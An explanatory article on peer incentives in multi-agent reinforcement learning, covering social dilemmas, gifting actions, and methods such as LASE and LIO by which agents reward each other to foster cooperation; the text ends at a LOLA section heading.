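# Peer incentives among learning agents: how agents learn to reward and penalize each other

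## What are peer incentives, and why would learning agents need them?

Reinforcement learning trains a program, the agent, by trial and error. The agent acts, its environment returns a numerical reward, and a learning rule makes the agent more likely to repeat actions that led to more reward. In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several agents learn in a shared environment, each with its own reward. Researchers have usually let only the environment set those rewards. In *Gifting in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Lupu and Precup (2020) called this an artificial restriction because it rules out gifts, negotiation and trade. Their agents can also reward one another.

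A peer incentive is a reward or penalty that one agent gives another. Peer incentives are mainly used in social dilemmas, where each agent gains by acting selfishly but all are worse off if everyone does. *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards* (Altmann, Phan and colleagues, 2026) describes them as a popular way to get agents to cooperate in such situations without a central controller.

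### The Prisoner's Dilemma

The smallest social dilemma is the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two agents choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. The payoffs below come from *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (Foerster, Chen and colleagues, 2017), and the same payoffs appear in much later work. The first number in each cell is the payoff to the agent that picks the row.

| | Co-player cooperates | Co-player defects |
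|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | −1, −1 | −3, 0 |
| **Defect** | 0, −3 | −2, −2 |

An agent that defects scores 0 instead of −1 against a cooperator and −2 instead of −3 against a defector, so it gains one point either way. The temptation to exploit a cooperator is called greed, and the temptation to defect to avoid being exploited is called fear. The Prisoner's Dilemma has both, but according to *A Review of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Learning* (Du, Leibo and colleagues, 2023), either one is enough for a social dilemma, provided that mutual cooperation also beats mutual defection, being exploited, and taking turns at exploiting each other.

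If an agent cooperates with probability *q* and its co-player with probability *p*, the agent's average payoff per round is −2 + 2*p* − *q*. Cooperating therefore lowers an agent's own payoff by 1 and raises its co-player's by 2. When the two learn independently, each can change only its own probability of cooperating, so each learns to cooperate less. *Learning to Incentivize Other Learning Agents* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2020) derives the exact updates. Without incentives, each update lowers the probability of cooperation by the same amount, whatever the co-player does. Both agents end up with −2 per round, though neither has misjudged its own reward.

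Repetition ought to help, since an agent that will meet its co-player again can answer defection with defection. In the endlessly repeated game mutual cooperation can be an equilibrium. Tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies the co-player's last move, supports it. Independent learners mostly miss it. Foerster and colleagues let pairs of agents condition their choice on the previous round and trained 50 pairs. These "naive learners", each treating the other as a fixed part of the environment, averaged −1.98 per round. The assumption behind their training is sound only for a co-player that has stopped learning, a point that Garrido-Merchán (2026) makes in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*

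Independent learning often ends in defection, but not always. Wolfe and Plotkin (2026), in *Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games*, simulated 2,500 selfish learners that all played one another and adjusted their strategies at the same time. With equal learning rates, the population ended in unconditional defection. With learning rates spread widely around the same average, it settled on a forgiving version of tit-for-tat, with nearly the best possible payoffs. Cooperating more raises an agent's payoff when its co-players' probability of cooperating is higher after a cooperation than after a defection by more than a threshold, the cost of cooperating divided by the benefit it gives (one half in their simulations, as in the table above). Slow learners keep reciprocating long enough to hold the population above that threshold. Pairs of learners can also reach high cooperation,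 low cooperation or full defection, depending on the learning rate and on how much weight they put on future rewards, according to *A brief review of evolutionary game dynamics in the reinforcement learning paradigm* (2026).

Cooperation of this sort depends on settings that no single agent controls. Training all agents on one shared reward would remove the dilemma, but Yang and colleagues argue that this does not scale easily to large populations and that self-interested parties may refuse it. Peer incentives change the payoffs but leave each agent selfish.

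### Markov games and the policy-gradient update

Most of the research uses Markov games, which are richer than a two-by-two table. A Markov game has a set of states. At every step, each agent observes some or all of the current state and picks an action. The agents' actions together determine the next state and each agent's reward. The Prisoner's Dilemma is a Markov game with a single state.

An agent's policy is the rule that gives the probability of each action for each observation. In current work it is usually a neural network with adjustable parameters θ. The return is the sum of the agent's rewards over time, with later rewards counting for less: at a discount factor of 0.96, the value Foerster and colleagues used for the Prisoner's Dilemma, a reward fifty steps away counts for about 13% of an immediate one. Policy-gradient methods raise the expected return by repeating one update:

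$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \beta \sum_t G_t \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid o_t)$$

Here $\pi_\theta(a_t \mid o_t)$ is the probability the policy gave to action $a_t$ after observation $o_t$, and the gradient ∇ is the change in parameters that would make this action more likely. $G_t$ is the return from step *t* onwards, and β is the learning rate. The update strongly increases the probability of actions followed by high returns. Most implementations subtract an estimate of the usual return from $G_t$, so that actions with worse results than usual become less likely.

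The formula includes the agent's return $G_t$ but no term for anyone else's welfare. A co-player who adds to the agent's reward changes $G_t$, and so changes the direction in which the agent learns.

In a Markov game, cooperation is usually a way of behaving over many steps, such as leaving some fruit on a tree, rather than a single action. *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (2017) therefore defined cooperation in terms of policies instead of actions. Researchers sort policies into cooperative and defecting ones, play them against each other many times, and enter the average returns in a two-by-two table. If the table meets the conditions for a social dilemma, the game is a sequential social dilemma.

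### What a payment does to the game

With peer incentives, the reward that agent *j* learns from has two parts:

$$r_j^{\text{total}} = r_j^{\text{ext}} + \sum_{i \neq j} r_{i \to j}$$

The first term is the extrinsic reward, which comes from the environment. The second is the sum of the incentives from every other agent *i*, with penalties counted as negative numbers. Giving an incentive may also reduce the giver's own reward.

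Suppose that both agents in the Prisoner's Dilemma promise to pay the other *x* for cooperating, out of their own reward.

| | Co-player cooperates | Co-player defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | −1, −1 | −3 + *x*, −*x* |
| **Defect** | −*x*, −3 + *x* | −2, −2 |

Against a cooperator, cooperating yields −1 and defecting yields −*x*. Against a defector, cooperating yields −3 + *x* and defecting yields −2. Both comparisons favour cooperation exactly when *x* is greater than 1, so a promise above 1 removes both greed and fear. Cooperation is then dominant, meaning it is better whatever the co-player does. For a policy-gradient learner, the slope changes from −1 to *x* − 1, so each update raises the probability of cooperation once *x* passes 1. When both agents cooperate, each gives and receives *x*, so both keep the −1 that the environment gave them.

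A selfish agent can gain by making such an offer. Its co-player's cooperation raises its reward by 2 and lowers the co-player's own by only 1, so any transfer between 1 and 2 leaves both better off. This holds even if only one agent makes an offer. If that agent promises 1.5 and keeps defecting, the cooperator ends with −3 + 1.5 and the defector with 0 − 1.5, so each gets −1.5 instead of the −2 of mutual defection. With a transfer of 1.1, the defector gets −1.1 and the cooperator −1.9, so nearly all of the gain goes to the agent that sets the amount. Yang and colleagues observed this division of roles when they paired an agent that had a learned incentive function with an ordinary policy-gradient learner. The ordinary learner cooperated, its partner defected, and their combined reward settled near −3, between the −4 of mutual defection and the −2 of mutual cooperation.

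This arithmetic assumes that the payer keeps its promise. Once the co-player has cooperated, paying *x* is a pure loss, so in a single round a selfish agent would keep the money. It will pay only if paying usefully changes what the co-player learns for later rounds, or if a protocol that every agent follows or a binding contract requires it.

### Who pays for the incentive

Incentives can differ in both their cost to the giver and their effect on the recipient. *Co-evolution of social reward and punishment under institutional interventions* (Nguyen, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) treats these as separate quantities. It models populations in which successful strategies spread, not reinforcement learners, but the distinction applies directly to reinforcement learners too.

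| Kind of incentive | Giver | Recipient | Change in the sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-sum transfer of *g* | −*g* | +*g* | none |
| Payment of *g* from a fixed budget | 0 | +*g* | +*g*, until the budget runs out |
| Reward of *g* created from nothing | 0 | +*g* | +*g*, without limit |
| Penalty of δ at a cost of ε | −ε | −δ | −(ε + δ) |

In a zero-sum transfer, as with money, the giver loses exactly what the recipient gains. Under a fixed budget, each agent starts every episode (one complete run of the game) with an allowance that it can give away but cannot keep. Lupu and Precup compare this to a government grant meant to encourage particular corporate behaviour. They also tried a budget that refills as the agent collects rewards from the environment, which gives successful agents more influence. Under both budgets, giving does not reduce the giver's own reward, and it increases the agents'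 total reward.

Other methods create reward without any allowance. Altmann and colleagues tabulate the payoffs under an existing token protocol, in which mutual cooperation adds two tokens to each agent's reward. With tokens worth 1, two cooperators in the Prisoner's Dilemma each end up with +1, although the environment gave them −1. The learned incentive functions of Yang and colleagues come close to this. Giving incentives counts against the giver only in the objective that trains its incentive function, and the weight on that term was zero in the Prisoner's Dilemma and one ten-thousandth in one of their larger games.

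Unlike rewards, penalties don't have to be used as long as everyone cooperates. A fine of more than 1 on defectors is enough to make cooperation the best reply to a cooperator who punishes. But if the threat fails, punishment can lower the total payoff even as cooperation rises. Suppose a cooperator gives up 0.5 to fine a defector 1.5. The cooperator ends with −3.5 and the defector with −1.5, a total of −5. If both had defected without fines, the total would have been −4.

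For this reason, "cooperation improved" can mean at least three things: agents chose the cooperative action more often, their total rewards rose, or their collective return (the sum of all agents' extrinsic rewards over an episode) rose. In the token example, when the pair moves from defection to cooperation, total reward per agent climbs from −2 to +1 but extrinsic reward climbs only from −2 to −1, so two thirds of the apparent gain comes from the tokens. Lupu and Precup count gifts in the returns they report. This doesn't change the average under zero-sum transfers, but with their fixed budget of 40, the average return per agent could rise by as much as 40 without anyone gathering more.

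The collective return leaves out what agents spend on penalizing others and what they lose when penalized. This omission matters if the reward stands for money, energy or time, because the losses are then real and should be counted. If the reward is only a training signal, penalties destroy nothing outside the learning process. Nguyen and colleagues, who subtract such losses, find that peer punishment promotes cooperation most strongly, while peer reward does more for the population's total payoff.

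### Three test games: Harvest, Cleanup and Coin

Most experiments with peer incentives use a few small grid worlds, each with a different kind of dilemma.

In **Harvest**, agents collect apples worth 1 each. Apples regrow faster where other apples remain nearby, and a patch that is stripped bare yields nothing more until the episode ends. Everyone benefits from leaving some apples, but any agent can take what the others leave. Agents can also fire a beam that puts another agent out of action for 25 steps. This tagging changes what the target can do but does not directly change its reward, so it is not itself a peer incentive. Lupu and Precup ran 10 agents for 1,000 steps, while Altmann and colleagues ran 12 agents for 250 steps with a small penalty for every step, so returns from the two versions are not comparable.

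**Cleanup** is a problem of effort. Apples are again worth 1, but they grow only if a nearby river is clean enough, and waste builds up in it over time. Cleaning earns no reward, and an agent has to leave the orchard to do it while the others stay and collect the apples. In the version Yang and colleagues used, each episode starts with so much waste that no apples grow until some agent cleans. A group does well if some agents clean and others harvest, so the obvious bargain is for harvesters to reward cleaners.

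In **Coin**, agents can gain by harming each other. Two agents, one red and one blue, move around a grid on which red and blue coins appear. An agent earns 1 point for picking up any coin, but if the coin is the other agent's colour, the other agent loses 2. This ratio of gain to harm is the same as for defecting in the Prisoner's Dilemma. If both agents grab every coin they can reach, on average half of the coins each one takes are the wrong colour, so both have an expected score of 0. Foerster and colleagues and Altmann and colleagues both track the share of coins that match the collector's colour, a measure that incentive rewards cannot inflate.

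## What happens when giving a reward is just another action?

The simplest way to let agents reward each other is to add a gifting action, which sends reward to another agent. In a grid world, an agent could then give reward as well as move, turn or fire a tagging beam. It has no built-in rule for when to give, so it has to learn whether giving is worthwhile with the same algorithm that it uses to learn to walk to an apple. Lupu and Precup were the first to study this in deep reinforcement learning, and later researchers have often used their gifting action as a baseline for more elaborate methods.

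### Gifting in Harvest

Lupu and Precup put ten agents in Harvest, the game of regrowing apples, and gave each one a gifting beam with the same range as its tagging beam. Each use split a gift of 1, the value of one apple, equally among the other agents within range. They compared three rules. Under the first, gifts were zero-sum and an agent could give as often as it liked. The second gave each agent a fixed budget of 40 per episode. The third gave each agent a replenishable budget, which started at zero and grew by 1 for every two apples the agent collected. Gifts received did not add to this budget, so agents could not fund each other's giving.

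Each agent learned with a Deep Q-Network, a neural network that estimates the return from each action, and usually took the action with the highest estimate. The agents acted entirely at random at first, and the share of random actions then fell steadily. Agents looked alike, so none could favour a co-player that had given to it before.

For about the first 1,000 training episodes, all the groups did equally well. Then the agents without gifting began gathering greedily and stripped the orchard. Their returns collapsed at around episode 1,500 and stayed low until about episode 3,500. Returns in both budget groups collapsed as deeply and for as long. The zero-sum agents dipped briefly, recovered, and reached their best level at around episode 2,500, nearly 2,000 episodes before the others. The other groups eventually reached that level too, so zero-sum gifting affected the course of learning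 more than the final returns.

### Accidental gifts

Generosity explains little of this result. In every group, the agents eventually protected the orchard by tagging each other often enough to cut the number of active gatherers to what the apples could support. The zero-sum agents did this sooner because they learned to aim sooner.

Lupu and Precup trace this to the agents' random actions. An agent that acts at random sometimes gives by accident, and under the zero-sum rule it loses reward each time another agent is in range. It can prevent the loss by tagging whoever stands in front of it, so agents learned to use the tagging beam before the orchard was in danger. While the other groups were collapsing, zero-sum agents fired about a quarter as often as agents without gifting but kept more co-players out of the game, so a much larger share of their shots must have hit. The budget rules gave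 agents no such reason to tag, because they lost no reward when they gave by accident.

Lupu and Precup also believe that agents used gifts to encourage restraint, and there is some evidence for this. They took copies of the agents saved at different points in training and ran them with both beams switched off. Every group eventually learned to strip the orchard, but the zero-sum agents saved between episodes 1,500 and 3,000 gathered more sustainably than the others and sometimes left isolated apples alone. However, the zero-sum agents had also trained among fewer active competitors because of the early tagging, and that alone could have slowed their shift toward overharvesting. An action that fined its user and delivered nothing to anybody would have separated the two explanations, but the experiments did not include one.

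Gifting died out under all three rules. Early on, zero-sum agents gave away more than they gathered, and many had a negative running score. Their gifting rate then fell to nearly zero. The budget groups kept a small rate only because agents with an empty budget sometimes used the gifting action to wait. Lupu and Precup see the decline as a best response, since an agent does better by enjoying others' gifts and gathering apples itself. They argue that lasting reciprocity requires many chances to give and a way to recognize cheaters, and that these agents lacked the second.

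### Why gifting adds no equilibrium

Wang, Beliaev and colleagues (2021), in *Emergent Prosociality in Multi-Agent Games Through Gifting*, proved that selfish agents have no reason to give in a one-shot game. Suppose two agents each choose an ordinary action *a* and also decide whether to give, with $d = 1$ for giving and $d = 0$ for not giving. With zero-sum gifts of size *g*, agent *i* receives

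$$u_i = r_i(a_i, a_j) - g\,d_i + g\,d_j$$

Whatever the co-player does, including whether it gives, agent *i*'s own decision to give appears only in the term $-g\,d_i$, so taking the same action without the gift always yields exactly *g* more. In game theory terms, not giving strictly dominates giving.

The equilibria of the game therefore stay the same. An agent that gives with any positive probability could do better by taking the same actions without the gift, so no equilibrium includes giving. If nobody gives, the payoffs are those of the original game, so no new equilibrium appears. Every original equilibrium survives because giving only adds worse options.

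In the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, mutual defection therefore remains the only equilibrium, however large the gift. In the earlier arithmetic, a promised payment above 1 made cooperation dominant because the payment depended on what the co-player did. An agent that gives a gift at the same moment as its co-player acts cannot make the gift depend on that action. The recipient gets the gift whether or not it cooperates, so the gift gives it no reason to cooperate.

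The proof covers only a single round. In a repeated game, an agent might behave differently after receiving a gift, so the giver could later recover what it gave up.

### How gifts can still change what agents learn

A game can have more than one equilibrium, and learning agents may settle in a worse one. Wang and colleagues studied this with the Stag Hunt, in which two agents each choose to hunt or forage. Hunting together gives the highest reward, but an agent that hunts alone takes a loss, *r*.

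| | Co-player hunts | Co-player forages |
|---|---|---|
| **Hunt** | 2, 2 | *r*, 1 |
| **Forage** | 1, *r* | 1, 1 |

Both agents hunting and both foraging are equilibria. The game has fear but no greed, since nobody gains by abandoning a co-player that hunts. If the co-player hunts with probability *p*, hunting pays more than foraging when $2p + r(1-p) > 1$, that is, when *p* is above $(1-r)/(2-r)$. The bigger the loss from hunting alone, the more confident an agent must be that its co-player will hunt.

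An equilibrium's basin of attraction is the set of starting policies from which learning leads to it. Gifts can shift the border between basins, though they cannot change the equilibria themselves. Wang and colleagues set the gift at 10 and counted how many of 1,024 training runs ended with both agents hunting.

| Risk | Lone hunter's payoff *r* | Hunting pays if the co-player hunts more than | Runs ending in hunting, no gifts | Runs ending in hunting, with gifts |
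|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | −2 | 75% of the time | 25.4% | 22.0% |
| Medium | −6 | 87.5% | 8.6% | 21.4% |
| High | −10 | 91.7% | 0.0% | 19.0% |

Gifting helped most where hunting alone was most dangerous. In the low-risk game it didn't help, and the small drop may be due to chance. Even with gifts, about four runs in five ended in foraging.

How can an action that agents soon abandon have this effect? Receiving gifts can't be the reason in a one-shot game, because a gift adds the same amount to everything the recipient might have done. The cost of giving can. Take a policy-gradient learner whose policy has an adjustable preference for each action. On average, each update changes the preference for action *a* in proportion to

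$$\pi(a)\,[u(a) - V]$$

where $\pi(a)$ is the current probability of the action, $u(a)$ its expected payoff, and *V* the average payoff of the whole policy. Suppose that both agents start by hunting 80% of the time in the high-risk game. Hunting then pays −0.4 on average and foraging pays 1. Without gifts, *V* is −0.12, so each update weakens hunting and the pair ends up foraging.

Now suppose both agents also give 10 at random half of the time. Leaving aside gifts received, which cancel out, each agent's own gifts lower its *V* by 5, to −5.12. Both actions without a gift do better than that average, foraging by 6.12 and hunting by 4.72. But the update multiplies each advantage by the action's probability, and the agent hunts without giving 40% of the time and forages without giving only 10% of the time. Hunting without a gift therefore gains 1.89 and foraging without a gift gains 0.61. As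 the updates continue, gifting fades and the probability of hunting passes 91.7%, above which hunting earns more than foraging even without gifts.

The same process strengthens foraging in agents that start out leaning towards it. Early learning would then depend mostly on which way the agents lean at the start, and much less on how risky hunting is. The measured rates fit this. With gifts, they are between 19% and 22% at all three levels of risk, somewhat below the one-in-four chance that two random starting policies both lean towards hunting. The calculation uses exact average updates, while real training uses noisy samples, so it shows a possible mechanism but does not prove that this mechanism produced the measured rates. If it did, Stag Hunt resembles Harvest in that the giver's loss drove most of the learning and the recipient's gain had little effect.

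Wang and colleagues accordingly treat gifting as a temporary aid to training. Even without gifting, agents can widen the basin, the set of starting policies that lead to cooperation. *Equilibrium Selection in Multi-Agent Policy Gradients via Opponent-Aware Basin Entry* (2026) started pairs of learners from every point on a 21-by-21 grid of policies in a Stag Hunt. Ordinary policy gradients led to cooperation from 27.0% of the starting points. Meta-MAPG, a method whose updates account for how co-players will learn, raised this to 42.6%. This experiment and the gifting one used different set-ups, so their percentages do not show which method is better.

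### Gifting in repeated games

Repeated games allow reciprocity, but agents have rarely learned it through a gifting action. Yang and colleagues gave ordinary learners such an action as a baseline in Escape Room, a small game described in the next section, and the baseline failed.

The most recent test, *Emergent Cooperation in Quantum Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Using Communication* (Kölle, Hager and colleagues, 2026), used agents that estimated the value of actions with simulated quantum circuits instead of neural networks. The agents played repeated versions of the Prisoner's Dilemma, Stag Hunt and Chicken, in which the worst outcome comes when neither player backs down. Each setting had 15 runs of 2,000 episodes, with 50 rounds per episode. Gifts were worth 1, and agents decided whether to give one separately from their move in the game.

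In the Prisoner's Dilemma, agents with zero-sum gifts soon stopped giving and ended in mutual defection, as agents without gifts did. Agents with a budget of 10 gifts per episode cooperated for short phases but did poorly overall. The best method in the comparison, a token protocol, reached mutual cooperation in more than 87% of rounds. In a low-risk Stag Hunt, agents with a budget partly learned to hunt after their co-player had hunted, but those with zero-sum gifts did not. In Chicken, zero-sum gifting ended with one agent exploiting the other almost as much as the game allows.

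These agents observed both players' previous moves but not their gifts, so they could not deliberately answer a gift with cooperation. The result is therefore better evidence about hidden gifts than about gifting in general. The size of the gift may matter too. Altmann and colleagues note that researchers have used an incentive value of 1 in several methods, including gifting, without analysing whether it suits the game. In the usual Prisoner's Dilemma, even a dependable payment of 1 for cooperating would only make an agent indifferent between cooperating and defecting.

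Learning to give can be hard even when the giver loses nothing by it. Malenfant and Richards (2025) studied such a case in *The challenge of hidden gifts in multi-agent reinforcement learning*. The gifts are objects rather than rewards, so they are not peer incentives, but agents face a similar learning problem. Two agents each have a locked door, and there is only one key. An agent earns a small reward for opening its own door, and both get a larger one if both doors open. The agent that uses the key first therefore has to drop it for the other. Neither agent has any reason to refuse, but an agent that finds the key cannot tell whether the other left it there.

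Every algorithm that Malenfant and Richards tried at first, including several designed for teamwork, opened both doors less often than agents acting at random. With most of the teamwork algorithms, agents almost stopped dropping the key. Showing agents whether their door was open and whether they held the key did not help. Plain policy-gradient learners did much better than random once they could see their own last action, though their results varied widely between runs. The reward for dropping the key comes late and only if the other agent uses the key well, so an agent has to remember dropping it to connect that action with the reward. An agent that sends reward in the hope of later cooperation faces the same delay, and also gives up some of its own reward.

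### LASE: giving in proportion to help

*Learning to Balance Altruism and Self-interest Based on Empathy in Mixed-Motive Games* (Kong, Huang and colleagues, 2024) presents LASE, a method in which each agent gives away part of its reward at every step. A formula sets each co-player's share according to how much that co-player has just helped, so agents don't have to learn when to give by trial and error.

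To measure help, agent *i* learns a function $Q_i$ that estimates its own future return after any combination of everyone's actions. It trains this function on its own extrinsic reward only. It also learns to predict what co-player *j* will do, by first constructing a guess at what *j* can see. The share that *i* gives to *j* among *N* agents is

$$w_{ij} = \frac{Q_i(a) - \sum_{a'_j} \hat{\pi}_j(a'_j)\, Q_i(a_{-j}, a'_j)}{(N-1)\,\left(\max_{a'_j} Q_i(a_{-j}, a'_j) - \min_{a'_j} Q_i(a_{-j}, a'_j)\right)}$$

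Here *a* is the combination of actions the agents took, $a_{-j}$ is the same combination without *j*'s action, and $\hat{\pi}_j$ is *i*'s prediction of *j*'s behaviour. The numerator is the value of what *j* did minus the value *i* had expected, with everyone else's actions held fixed. The denominator scales the result so that no co-player gets more than $1/(N-1)$ of *i*'s reward. If *j* did worse than expected, the formula gives a negative number and LASE sets the share to zero. The gifts are zero-sum transfers, so agent *i* keeps only what it does not give away, and it trains its policy on the reward it has after all agents have exchanged gifts.

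With two agents, the formula simplifies so that if *i* expects *j* to cooperate with probability *p*, then *i* gives away a share $1 - p$ of its reward when *j* cooperates and nothing when *j* defects. Agents therefore give more when cooperation was less expected. When *j* cooperates, an agent that expected this 30% of the time gives away 70% of its reward, and one that expected it 90% of the time gives away 10%.

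This creates a pull towards cooperation that weakens as cooperation becomes normal. Kong and colleagues used a Prisoner's Dilemma that pays 1 for mutual cooperation, 0 for mutual defection, 1.2 for exploiting a cooperator and −0.2 for being exploited. When both agents cooperate with probability *p* and predict each other correctly, their update rule reduces, for these payoffs, to a step proportional to $1 - 1.2p$. The step is positive when *p* is below five sixths and negative when it is above. Agents don't stay at full cooperation because the gifts vanish once everybody expects cooperation, and defecting becomes tempting again. The trained agents cooperated somewhat more than this, settling at a probability of about 0.93. They could also respond to the previous round, which the derivation leaves out.

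Kong and colleagues then tested groups of LASE agents in four grid-world games: Coin, Cleanup, a spatial Stag Hunt, and a Snowdrift game in which removing a drift subtracts 4 from the remover's reward and adds 6 to every agent's. LASE agents came close to the best possible total reward in Stag Hunt and Snowdrift. In Coin and Cleanup, they avoided widespread defection but earned less than agents trained to maximize the group's total reward. The table gives total reward in larger versions of two games, with eight agents.

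| Method | Cleanup | Snowdrift |
|---|---|---|
| LASE | 56.5 | 232.6 |
| Inequity aversion: unequal rewards count against an agent | 20.8 | 227.8 |
| Social influence: agents earn a bonus for affecting what others do | 3.5 | 207.5 |
| Learned incentive function | 1.3 | 20.3 |
| Independent selfish learners | 0.1 | 135.0 |

The lead is large in Cleanup and slight in Snowdrift. If the rewards per drift stayed the same in the larger game, clearing all twelve drifts would have earned the group 528, more than twice what LASE reached. Yang and colleagues' learned incentive function may have scored low partly because of its tuning, since Kong and colleagues mention that users have to set the scale of its incentives by hand for each game.

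In the four-agent version of Cleanup, one LASE agent did all the cleaning and collected no apples. The other three sent it more gifts than they sent each other, which narrowed the gap in reward. Kong and colleagues measured equality as 1 minus the Gini index of inequality, so 1 means identical rewards. LASE scored 0.80 and the group-reward agents scored 0.50. Selfish learners scored 0.82, but only because they all earned almost nothing.

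### How LASE limits exploitation

An agent that gives can attract co-players that only take. The formula limits how much they can take by giving nothing to a co-player that does no better than expected and by capping each co-player's portion. To test this, Kong and colleagues placed one LASE agent in Cleanup with three scripted co-players: one always cleaned, one always went for apples, and one acted at random. The LASE agent gave the largest share to the cleaner, less to the random agent, and least to the apple collector.

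In a more demanding test, one LASE agent trained alongside three selfish learners that could not give gifts. Four selfish learners end up with almost nothing in Cleanup, because nobody cleans. The LASE agent's gifts led one of the three to start cleaning, while the LASE agent and the other two gathered apples. When Kong and colleagues replaced the LASE agent with one trained to maximize the group's total reward, the group did about as well, but that agent did all the cleaning itself and earned nothing.

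The formula rewards a co-player only for helping the giver, so a co-player whose work benefits only third parties gets no gift from that giver. Agents cannot refuse a gift, and Kong and colleagues leave open what would happen if they could. The method also works only where agents choose from a fixed list of actions.

LASE also sidesteps the dominance problem. Its agents do not choose whether to give, because the formula fixes the shares and learning changes only how the agents act in the game. An agent that could switch off the formula for a single step would keep more reward in that step, as Wang and colleagues' proof implies. Whether the agent would switch off the formula for good depends on how much it gains later from the cooperation its gifts encourage, but Kong and colleagues did not give their agents that choice.

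## How can an agent learn which incentives will change a co-player's behaviour?

LASE uses a formula to set how much each agent gives, so its agents never have to learn which gifts work, but agents that set their own incentives do. A reward changes the recipient's behaviour only after the recipient has learned from it, which usually takes many updates over many episodes. Ordinary reinforcement learning credits an action only with the rewards that follow it in the same episode. The giver therefore quickly learns how much reward it loses by making a gift, but rarely learns how much it gains from the later change in the recipient's behaviour.

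### Escape Room

Yang and colleagues designed a small game, Escape Room, to study this problem. The game has *N* agents, which begin at a start position and can each move to a lever or a door. The door opens only if at least *M* agents are at the lever. An agent at the open door receives a reward of 10 and the episode ends, while an agent that pulls the lever loses 1. If too few agents pull the lever, every agent that changes position loses 1. Agents that stay put lose nothing, and an episode lasts at most five steps.

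With two agents and one needed at the lever, the best possible total is 10 − 1 = 9. With three agents and two needed at the lever, it is 8. Every agent wants to be at the door, but an agent there earns easily enough to reward the others for pulling the lever. The agents announce their moves before they hand out rewards, so they can reward lever-pulling in particular. They could not do this if they acted and gave rewards at the same moment, as in Wang and colleagues' proof.

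Suppose that the first of two agents always goes to the door and gives the second a reward of *x* whenever the second pulls the lever. The second pulls it with probability *p* and otherwise stays at the start. The first agent earns 10 if the door opens and −1 if it does not, which averages 11*p* − 1, and it gives away *xp* on average. Within an episode, raising *x* by one unit lowers the first agent's average return by *p*. If *x* is above 1, the second agent gains by pulling the lever, so *p* rises over the following episodes. By then the first agent's return is higher whether or not it gives the reward, so its updates still favour giving less.

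Yang and colleagues tested this with ordinary policy-gradient learners. Agents that could not give rewards stayed at the start or ran for the door, and their total reward was negative. Other agents could send a fixed reward of 2, 1.5 or 1.1, or any amount up to 2, and lost whatever they sent. Over 20 runs, these agents solved the game only some of the time.

A one-sided version of the game, in which only one agent can use the door and only the other can pull the lever, gives more direct evidence about the cause. Ordinary learners with a giving action did not cooperate in this version. Yang and colleagues then built a giver that kept its behaviour fixed while the recipient learned over many episodes, and that updated only on its average return in test episodes at the end. This giver raised the agents' total reward. An agent can therefore learn to give by trial and error if it waits long enough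 to see the recipient change, but learning was slow, and the method needed a recipient that learned fast.

### Learning to Incentivize Others, step by step

Yang and colleagues' own method, Learning to Incentivize Others (LIO), avoids the wait by calculating how a reward will change the recipient's next update. Each LIO agent has a policy, with parameters θ, that chooses its moves in the game, and a separate incentive function, with parameters η. The incentive function is a second neural network that takes the agent's own observation and the actions its co-players have just chosen, and outputs one reward for each co-player.

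LIO agents can reward each other but not penalize each other, because every reward they give lies between zero and a cap. Yang and colleagues set the cap by hand, at 3 in the Prisoner's Dilemma and 2 in their other games, so that a reward could outweigh what an agent loses by cooperating. A cap of 2 would be too low in a game where an agent loses 10 by cooperating.

Training repeats four steps:

1. The agents play an episode with their current policies and incentive functions.
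2. Each agent updates its policy on its total reward, incentives included.
3. The agents play a second episode with the updated policies.
4. Each agent changes its incentive function in the direction that would have raised its own extrinsic return in the second episode.

Step 2 is the policy-gradient update from the first section. For recipient *j*, it is

$$\hat\theta_j = \theta_j + \beta \sum_t G_t^j(\eta_i)\, \nabla_{\theta_j} \log \pi_j(a_t^j \mid o_t^j)$$

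where $\hat\theta_j$ stands for the recipient's new parameters and β for its learning rate. The return $G_t^j$ depends on the giver's parameters $\eta_i$ because it includes the rewards that giver *i* handed out.

In step 4, the giver wants to raise $J_i$, its expected extrinsic return in the second episode. Its incentive function affects $J_i$ only by changing the recipients' policies, so the chain rule gives

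$$\nabla_{\eta_i} J_i = \sum_{j \neq i} \left( \frac{\partial \hat\theta_j}{\partial \eta_i} \right)^{\!\top} \nabla_{\hat\theta_j} J_i$$

The matrix $\partial \hat\theta_j / \partial \eta_i$ measures how the recipient's new parameters would have differed if the giver had paid slightly different rewards. Only the return in the recipient's update depends on $\eta_i$, so

$$\frac{\partial \hat\theta_j}{\partial \eta_i} = \beta \sum_t \nabla_{\theta_j} \log \pi_j(a_t^j \mid o_t^j)\, \left( \nabla_{\eta_i} G_t^j \right)^{\!\top}$$

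The vector $\nabla_{\hat\theta_j} J_i$ measures how the giver's return would change if the recipient's policy shifted a little:

$$\nabla_{\hat\theta_j} J_i = \mathbb{E}\left[ \nabla_{\hat\theta_j} \log \hat\pi_j(\hat a^j \mid \hat o^j)\, Q_i(\hat s, \hat a) \right]$$

Hats mark quantities from the second episode, and $Q_i$ is the giver's expected extrinsic return given everyone's actions. This is an ordinary policy gradient, except that it combines the recipient's policy with the giver's reward. Multiplying the matrix by the vector increases incentives that moved the recipient's policy in a direction useful to the giver and reduces those that moved it the other way.

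In the Escape Room example, the recipient's update is $\hat p = p + \beta(x - 1)$, and the giver's extrinsic return is $11\hat p - 1$. Raising the incentive *x* by one unit raises $\hat p$ by β, which increases the giver's extrinsic return by 11β. The LIO agent therefore increases the incentive where an ordinary learner reduces it.

This calculation is called differentiating through a co-player's update. Standard machine-learning software does it automatically if the program keeps the recipient's new parameters as a function of η instead of storing them as plain numbers. The sum has one term per recipient, so the computation grows in proportion to the number of agents. With five agents, three of whom were needed at the lever, LIO still reached the best total, 17.

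The second episode matters because it measures an incentive's effect after the recipient has learned from it. When Yang and colleagues used a single episode for both updates in the one-sided game, the giver's results were noisier and worse, and it gave away more reward than it needed to. Using two episodes per update need not double the number of episodes played. In *Adaptive Incentive Design with Multi-Agent Meta-Gradient Reinforcement Learning* (2021), a central planner uses the same gradient and reuses the second episode of each round as the first episode of the next.

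### LOLA: shaping through moves in the game

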